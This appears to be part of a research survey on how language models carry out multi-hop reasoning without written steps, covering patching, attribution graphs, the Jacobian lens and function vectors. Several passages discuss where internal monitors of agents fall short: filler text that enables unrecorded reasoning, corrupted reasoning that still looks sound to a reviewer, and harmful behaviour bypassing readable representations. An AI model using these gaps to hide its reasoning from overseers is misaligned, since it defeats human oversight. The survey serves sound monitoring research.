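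Two repairs provide stronger evidence. The first trained only the upper layers further, giving them the held-out facts as pairs of activations instead of words, and substantially improved the second hop. The second was the remedy mentioned earlier, running the same layers twice, done here by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. This builds the effect of back-patching into the model, so no manual intervention is needed. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 per cent on questions with a held-out second fact, and to 84 per cent when both facts were held out. On real facts in natural language, the same model reached 79 and 66 per cent respectively.

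This fits Biran and colleagues' results well and gives a definite reason why a model can answer two questions separately but fail to combine them. The same mismatch may cause the failures in Llama or Pythia, but this is still a guess because those models are several times deeper and saw their facts in many more contexts.

### When there is no bridge entity to find

As with Lisbon and Portuguese, a direct association can replace the intermediate step. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It might reach the correct answer, the United States, by first identifying the year as 1984, or it might give that answer because "United States" often appears near Johansson's name or is a common answer to questions about countries.

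Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test to exclude such shortcuts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also removed questions that a model could answer with the starting entity deleted. The models they compared were about a third as accurate on this test as on a similar one without these precautions. They found that 85 per cent of the questions in an earlier two-hop dataset about celebrities were open to a shortcut.

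On the stricter test, GPT-4o combined two facts without written steps in 7.6 per cent of the cases where it could answer both single questions, compared with 92.8 per cent when it wrote out its steps. GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither number describes current systems. The 7.6 per cent mostly reflects questions with a year as the bridge entity, which make up about 96 per cent of the test. Without written steps, GPT-4o scored 5.7 per cent on those questions and 84.5 per cent on questions with a country as the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, an open model, and found the bridge entity in its activations more often for countries than for years.

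Shortcuts can arise for reasons other than two names appearing together. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten worked examples of a two-step task and then a new case. They used the logit lens to follow the intermediate result through the layers of Llama 3 3B. When the task was to give the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the model got the year right. In most individual cases, the intermediate result either appeared clearly or did not, and whether it appeared had little to do with the model's accuracy on the task.

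The arrangement of the model's word vectors did predict whether it showed signs of an intermediate step. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's vector gives a result close to the answer's vector. The better this approximation worked, the fewer signs of an intermediate step there were. The model seems to have learned each of these tasks as a single relation between input and answer. The logit lens can miss information stored in other forms, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with Patchscopes and with interventions.

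An internal check that looks for the intermediate step is hard to interpret when the step is missing. The model may have guessed, or it may have learned the answer directly and be perfectly reliable. Making models larger doesn't remove this difficulty. At 1 billion parameters, Llama 3 failed in 72 per cent of cases to combine facts that it could use separately. At 405 billion parameters it failed in 39 per cent, no better than at 70 billion.

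### Chains of three and four hops

Biran and colleagues expected longer questions to work like two-hop ones, with each step resolved in a slightly later layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, again using Patchscopes. Two-hop questions followed the expected order. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the starting entity only at layer 5.6. The answer could not become readable first if the model resolved the hops strictly in order.

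Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from the far end of the reasoning chain, and that attention in later layers selects the ones relevant to the question. They compare this process to intuition. When they replaced individual activations with noisy versions, they found that the early recall at the last token affected the answer, more so in the weaker model and on longer questions.

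It could also be a shortcut. A four-hop question may contain enough clues for a model to guess the kind of answer wanted and name a common example, and Liu and colleagues filtered their questions less strictly than Yang, Kassner and colleagues did. The sample is also small, with 275 correctly answered four-hop questions for Llama 3 and 42 for GPT-J. Still, Biran and colleagues' two-hop results show a hint of the same pattern. In three of their four Llama models, the bridge entity became readable at the last token slightly later, on average, than the answer did. So working through the hops in order is probably the most visible route through these models but not the only one.

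### Logic problems

Logic problems, like the tree task, supply all their facts in the prompt, so the model has no stored association between the start of the chain and its end. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied how Mistral and Google's Gemma 2 handle simple implications. They found attention heads that locate the relevant rule, then others that move information, process it and decide the answer. To test the locating heads, they swapped the positions of two rules, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and patched activations between the two versions. The heads they had already identified produced the largest effects.

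*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of cases, with 11 kinds of logical rule, problems of one or two steps, and four models (two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The model has to answer "True" or "False" immediately.

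Researchers ablated each part of the prompt in turn at every layer. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. On harder problems, the answer still depended on the original truth values in late layers, which may mean the model had to retrieve them again.

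Chen and colleagues sorted the important attention heads into three groups: heads that mark where one part of the prompt ends, heads that gather information within a part, and heads that look back at the truth values. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top heads from all three groups reduced accuracy from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent, close to chance. Ablating heads from outside the groups reduced it far less. The division was much less clear in the Llama and Mistral families. Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever group they removed, and Mistral's fell sharply even when they removed heads outside the groups.

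The results for Llama and Mistral also call for caution because a good share of their "successful reasoning" may be luck. The analysis uses only pairs of prompts for which the model answered both the original and the altered version correctly. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B did so for 75 per cent of pairs, Llama for 38 per cent and Mistral for 35 per cent. There are only two possible answers to each prompt, so random guessing would get both right for 25 per cent of pairs.

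Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, let models write out their steps but studied the unwritten choice made just before each one. They gave five models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B, worked examples and lists of facts and rules. The models were least certain at three points in each step: choosing a fact to use, deciding whether to add another, and choosing the rule to apply. For each decision, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which a small change to the facts or rules called for a different choice, and patched attention heads between the two prompts.

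Restoring about 3 per cent of the heads recovered nearly all of the original preference when the model was choosing a fact or a rule, and 60 to 85 per cent when it was deciding whether to add another fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single head accounted for around 30 per cent of the effect on choosing a rule. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers and were much harder to isolate. Restoring or removing the top ones had little effect, presumably because other heads read the same information. The findings held across three styles of written reasoning, which is better evidence than most of these studies have that the results don't depend on wording. But all three styles came with worked examples, so the heads might have less effect when the model has only an instruction.

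Nguyen and colleagues also ablated the top heads for all three decisions together, again about 3 per cent of the total. On their own problems, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero. On two established logic tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, Microsoft's phi-4 dropped to 35 and 41 per cent, while removing the same number of random heads had much less effect. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, but by less. The heads are therefore important for deduction but not used only for it. Some of the damage may come from the method, because setting a head's output to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

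The damaged models still wrote reasoning in the correct format, with each line naming a fact and a rule and drawing a conclusion, but the conclusions no longer followed. A reviewer who skimmed the text for signs of careful reasoning could easily have approved it, whereas a check on the relevant heads might have caught the problem. Such a check would only work if these heads fail in a recognisable way when an undamaged model makes a mistake, and nobody has shown that they do.

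### Arithmetic by many small rules

The logic studies found something like a procedure, with different parts of the model handling different stages. Children learn a procedure for arithmetic at school, and in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with no worked examples.

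In the Llama 3 8B circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers from about halfway through the model onward build up the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance by their measure, though another set of components might have scored equally well. Within each of the later MLP layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5 per cent) were enough for a good result.

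Each of those neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it, rather than carrying out subtraction. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Together, such neurons can produce an exact answer. Suppose one raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three conditions. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

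The researchers tested the account by removing the neurons that implement the rules. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. Choosing neurons whose rules matched a particular sum and removing 25 per layer was enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero. When Llama got a sum wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support than when it got a sum right, although no fewer rules matched.

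A researcher can locate a circuit and show that it accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, yet find no sequence of steps in it to read. An internal check on arithmetic could not look for a missed borrow, because the model never borrows. It could at best measure how strongly the rules agree, which might work as a confidence score but would not identify an error in the method. Pan and colleagues describe a related weakness, found by Lin and colleagues (2025), in which models treat operations such as subtraction as if the order of the numbers made no difference. This shortcut works on problems that follow a fixed template but fails when the statements are shuffled.

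The way these models receive numbers may largely explain how they do arithmetic. Llama 3 8B reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method works on. Nikankin and colleagues think a model given one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

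## Tracing silent reasoning in production models

A researcher who looks for a bridge entity by patching has to know in advance which entity to expect. Two methods from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, instead start from a prompt and list the concepts it activates. An attribution graph (March 2025) maps how those concepts influenced each other and the next token. The Jacobian lens (July 2026) lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, but doesn't show how the model arrived at them. Anthropic applied both methods to models it sells, but the weights of those models are private, so outsiders can repeat the work only on open models.

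### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by replacing the MLP layers with something easier to read. They use a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a layer's computation: it reads what an MLP layer reads and tries to produce what the layer produces, using a few active features in between. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The imitated output of MLP layer ℓ is therefore

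sum over layers 1 to ℓ of (active features in that layer × what each writes to layer ℓ).

One feature can replace a chain of near-duplicate features, which simplifies the graphs considerably. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The stand-in imitates the original model only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model, the result agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of prompts. They had left out the easiest tokens, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. To make the stand-in match the original on a particular prompt, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix each head's attention pattern (how much it reads from each position) at its value in the original run. The stand-in then gives exactly the original output, but these corrections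 guarantee that, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there.

With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear:

edge weight = activation of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target.

A feature's total input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", so the edge between them has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total is 3, and the researcher can see that Texas contributed 2.

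About a hundred features are active at each position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then label the features and group those that play the same role. In one prompt, for example, they grouped three features that responded to different uses of the word "digital", because only the initial D mattered for the acronym the model was completing. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. The simplified diagrams in the published work therefore depend on human judgment, which would take a lot of work to supply for every action an agent proposes.

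### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". After grouping, the main paths look roughly like this:

```
Dallas  ---> Texas ----------+
   |                         |
   +------- shortcut --------+---> say "Austin"
                             |
capital ---> say a capital --+
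```

The graph describes the stand-in, so they tested its findings by intervening in Claude itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the original value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not Texas. When they inhibited "say a capital" directly, the model answered with something other than a capital.

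They then ran a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some required activating the new features more strongly.

The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributes without intervention. The two cities appear together in many documents, so this is the kind of question that Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed from their stricter test. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to reason through Texas and use the shortcut at the same time, so a reviewer who finds the two-step route in a graph cannot conclude that the answer depends on it alone.

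When the model was asked to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the predicted last word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

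Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. These parallel paths resemble the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in smaller open models.

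### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That may be good enough for research, where a scientist can move on to another prompt, but an internal check has to deal with whatever action the agent proposes.

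Attention is the largest gap in these graphs. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why it read from that position. The model completed the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. They also held attention patterns fixed when they tested their graphs, so those tests would miss the same effects.

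This limitation is serious for multi-step reasoning, where choosing which fact to fetch next is often the hard part. In the tree-climbing model described earlier, attention heads make that choice. An attribution graph of that model would show parent nodes arriving at the last position, but not how each head selected the right edge.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied what an activation disposes the model to say, rather than the connections. The logit lens can show this only crudely because it assumes that every layer represents a word in the same way. That assumption is roughly true near the final layers but increasingly false in earlier ones. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step to account for this difference.

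A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much each number in one vector changes after a tiny change to each number in another. Here the first vector is the residual stream after the final layer, and the second is the residual stream at some earlier layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables on 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

J(ℓ) = average of (change in the final vector at position t′ ÷ tiny change in the layer ℓ vector at position t),

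where the average covers all the prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's final output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

The average matters because the slopes on a single prompt reflect both the general tendency to say a word and how the model uses the concept on that prompt. An activation for "spider" might promote "eight" in one context and "web" in another. Across many contexts, these effects should mostly average out, leaving the tendency to say "spider". Including later positions also helps, because a model may represent a concept long before the word for it is likely to appear in the output.

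Once the averaged table exists, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, which would be little enough compute to run routinely. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found useful readouts between about layers 38 and 92, on a scale where 0 is the bottom layer and 100 is the top. The words read out below that range are mostly noise, and those above it are just the next token.

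The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part never explains more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

### Changing an intermediate step

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts at every position, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

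They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The top answer changed to fit the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap like this might work only because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8", so that replacing spider with ant also replaces the answer. If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer directly should take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5 the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

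Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the readable part of an activation contributes causally to the reasoning or merely accompanies it. They built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, usually 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

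| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged activation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder lost most of its effect when the concept could not re-enter the J-space at a later layer. A check that reads only the J-space, a small part of the activation, could therefore still catch much of what determines the answer, at least on questions of this kind.

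The lens can also follow longer chains. Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" with 49, without writing any steps. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the readout at about layer 71, 42 did so about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that activations at the same depths affected the answer. The model may compute each sum using many small rules, as the graph for 36 + 59 suggests, but it combined the results in the order a person would.

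Such calculations can be unrelated to the text the model is writing. Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through copying the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

Swaps are less reliable when one concept serves many purposes. For example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form the lens does not match.

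In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment judgments. On school mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written text held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

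### Contents without a circuit

A word in the readout may play no part in what the model is doing. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens listed "Spanish" whether the model was answering questions about the passage or continuing it. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, suggests that the model has at least two ways of using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one.

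Sonnet 4.5 can also use a quantity that the lens does not show. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not affect the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

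The readout also consists of single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together, and some concepts have no short name. The list doesn't show how its words relate, so "bypass" in a readout would be as ambiguous as the "bypassing authentication" flag in the login example. The lens can detect a bug in code that the model is reading, but the reader would still need to interpret the list.

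The lens's main limitation is that it shows intermediate results, not the circuit that produces them. A successful swap shows that "spider" affected the answer, but not which attention heads and MLP layers identified the spider or looked up how many legs it has. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not explained how contents enter the J-space. They did find a set of attention heads, about 1 per cent of those in the useful band, that seem to carry its contents between positions. When they disabled those heads, 67 per cent of the top 25 words remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they disabled the same number of random heads. This identifies part of the mechanism that moves contents between positions, but not the circuit that does the reasoning.

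Attribution graphs and the lens complement each other. A graph gives an account of how the model produced one token, but it takes considerable resources and often fails. The lens takes far fewer resources and covers many positions, but readers have to guess at the connections.

### Replications, criticism and a better lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work before publication. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, broadly welcomed it but raised several objections. Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory behind the title's "global workspace", which holds that the brain has a small shared workspace whose contents many specialised processes can use. They wrote that the draft had not shown the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts, and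 that a capacity of 25 concepts seemed too large.

Gurnee and colleagues responded with new experiments. In one, they gave the model inputs that blended two countries' names, such as France and China. The activation reflected the proportions of the blend in early layers, but settled close to one country or the other from about layer 38. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the start of the useful band. They also had the model read lists of unrelated words. Only about six words were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the capacity is limited, but thought it unclear whether the limits are like a person's.

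Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the lens on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for the same set of reviews. His team replicated several of the results, including the multilingual ones, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the case for a separate intermediate step in Qwen. Perhaps "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a fixed "capital city" direction, so the model could work out "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of a similar shortcut in Llama.

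Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and that the difference in depth rules out this explanation for Claude. He attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes by his team or a weaker model. This is plausible, but it means the best evidence for silent intermediate steps comes from models whose internals only Anthropic can inspect. Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory of this kind and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. He considers the lens a method for finding variables, not algorithms, and expects it to produce many false positives. He would use it mainly to suggest explanations that can be tested with other methods.

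The Jacobian lens did worse on GPT-2, which is far smaller. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did in all 11 layers tested. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference, and Nanda points out that in Anthropic's own tests 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of a J-space. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space depends on model size, so anyone who wants to use the lens on a new model has to test it there first.

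Two later versions deal with noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how errors spread through the backward pass, the calculation that produces the slopes, and gets clearer readouts from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include that change in their J++ lens. They noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes, which spoil the average, so they sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these using learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. They also filter out tokens that appear without good reason.

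The J++ lens is still a single table per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary. The lens improves the readout of these steps but doesn't show which parts of the model produced them.

### How many steps models can take silently

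How much an internal check could find depends on how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. This is hard to measure because a model may have memorised the answer. Researchers can avoid that problem by teaching a model invented facts, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models are much worse at combining invented facts than at combining facts from their original training.

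In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

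| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7 per cent on two-hop questions, and no model did noticeably better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain. Google doesn't let users switch off that model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and may have missed some cases. Both companies have since released newer models, but newer models don't always score higher. Opus 4 did better on this test than its successor, Opus 4.5.

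The filler contains no information about the question, yet it nearly doubled some scores. Each extra token passes through the same number of layers, so the filler probably lets the model do more work in parallel rather than follow a longer chain of dependent steps. The tree-climbing model used spare positions in a similar way. Text that looks harmless to a reviewer can therefore help a model reason without recording any of the reasoning.

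Looking up a fact late in the chain seems to be especially hard. Opus 4.5 correctly added uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died in all 128 attempts. When a question of this type asked for the element whose atomic number matched the sum, Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Gemini 3 Pro with filler succeeded 80 per cent of the time. On a larger set of such questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent when asked only for the sum and 7.3 per cent when asked for the element. This fits Biran and colleagues' account of second hops that come too late.

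Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables containing all the facts it needed. With the question and tables repeated several times, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. This was simple matching, which is much easier than most reasoning. But a coding agent also usually has the relevant files in its prompt, and may need to recall little from its weights. It could then reason silently through more steps than the scores on trivia questions suggest, so a reviewer can't assume that it would have to write down a fourth step.

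## Experiments on how a model picks up a task from an instruction alone

Before a coding agent reasons silently about how to speed up a login service, it has to work out from an instruction what the user wants. A check that could read from a model's internals which task the model has picked up might catch an agent doing something other than what it was told. But most experiments on how models pick up tasks use prompts with worked examples rather than instructions alone, because examples are much easier to manipulate.

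### What examples offer that an instruction doesn't

A model should continue the prompt "hot → cold; big → small; early → late; fast →" with "slow". Shuffling the answers gives "hot → late; big → cold; early → small; fast →", which has the same words, length and format, but whose examples no longer demonstrate antonyms. The original and shuffled prompts form the clean and corrupted pair that activation patching requires.

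The instruction "Give the opposite of fast" has no closely matched control prompt. Shuffling its words produces either gibberish or a sentence the model can still interpret. Deleting the instruction removes the request but also shortens the prompt. Swapping in another instruction introduces a second task, so any difference between the runs reflects both tasks. These comparisons are all usable, but they test slightly different things.

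It is also unclear what a successful experiment would have found. A model learns most antonyms in training, so the prompt may only have to select an ability the model already has. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) divided learning from examples into two parts, according to *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025). Task recognition means working out which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Task learning means working out from the examples which inputs go with which answers. If the examples label every happy review "negative", a model that only recognises the task will still label reviews in the usual way, while a model that learns from the examples will reverse the labels.

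A zero-shot prompt gives the model an instruction but no input-output examples. If the instruction describes an unfamiliar rule, the model has to follow it by combining abilities it already has. A researcher who traces a zero-shot task may therefore find only the components that select an ability, and not the ones that carry it out.

### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a single vector can act as such a switch. They tested more than 40 simple tasks on models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For antonyms in GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, the procedure is:

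1. Run the model on many antonym prompts with worked examples, keep those it gets right, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled answers. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head and across the tasks, then keep the ten heads with the largest average rise.
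3. Add up those ten heads' antonym averages. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
4. Give the model a prompt without examples, such as "fast →", and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the layers.
5. Count how often the model now gives the right antonym.

As an invented example of step 2, suppose the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.05 after shuffled examples and 0.12 when one head's output is replaced with its average from step 1. That head scores 0.07 on this prompt. Step 1 averages over prompts with different answers, so whatever is specific to "cold" or "small" should mostly cancel out, leaving what the antonym prompts have in common.

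A related method, which *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes from this one, takes a "task vector" directly from the residual stream without choosing any heads. Todd and colleagues had started with something similar. Averaging the whole residual stream at layer 12 gave GPT-J 24.3 per cent accuracy on antonyms without examples. Choosing heads worked better, as these averages over six tasks show:

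| | GPT-J | GPT-J with the vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given proper examples. Even the control with shuffled examples is imperfect. Its scores are fairly high even without the vector, partly because a model can sometimes guess the task from examples with wrong answers.

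The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Without the vector, GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4 per cent of the time after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x. With the vector, it did so 52.7 per cent of the time, even though the sentence calls for a synonym.

The effect fell sharply when the researchers added the vector in late layers. They conclude that the vector triggers computation in later layers rather than doing the task itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports this with results from 12 tasks and six models. The better a model did on a task without help, the better the vector worked (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). This would be expected if the vector selects an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

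### Which heads matter when there are examples

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already offered a competing explanation, arguing that induction heads, the pattern-copying heads described earlier, play a major part in learning from examples in general, in large models as well as small ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that make up function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

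Yin and Steinhardt took the 2 per cent of heads that scored highest as induction heads and the 2 per cent that scored highest as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But heads that scored highly as one kind also tended to score fairly highly as the other, so ablating many induction heads removed some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap widened as models grew, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally.

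Yin and Steinhardt disagree with the 2022 paper partly over what to measure. That paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples, which is closer to what people mean by picking up a task.

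In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Copying may be an easy first solution that training later improves on.

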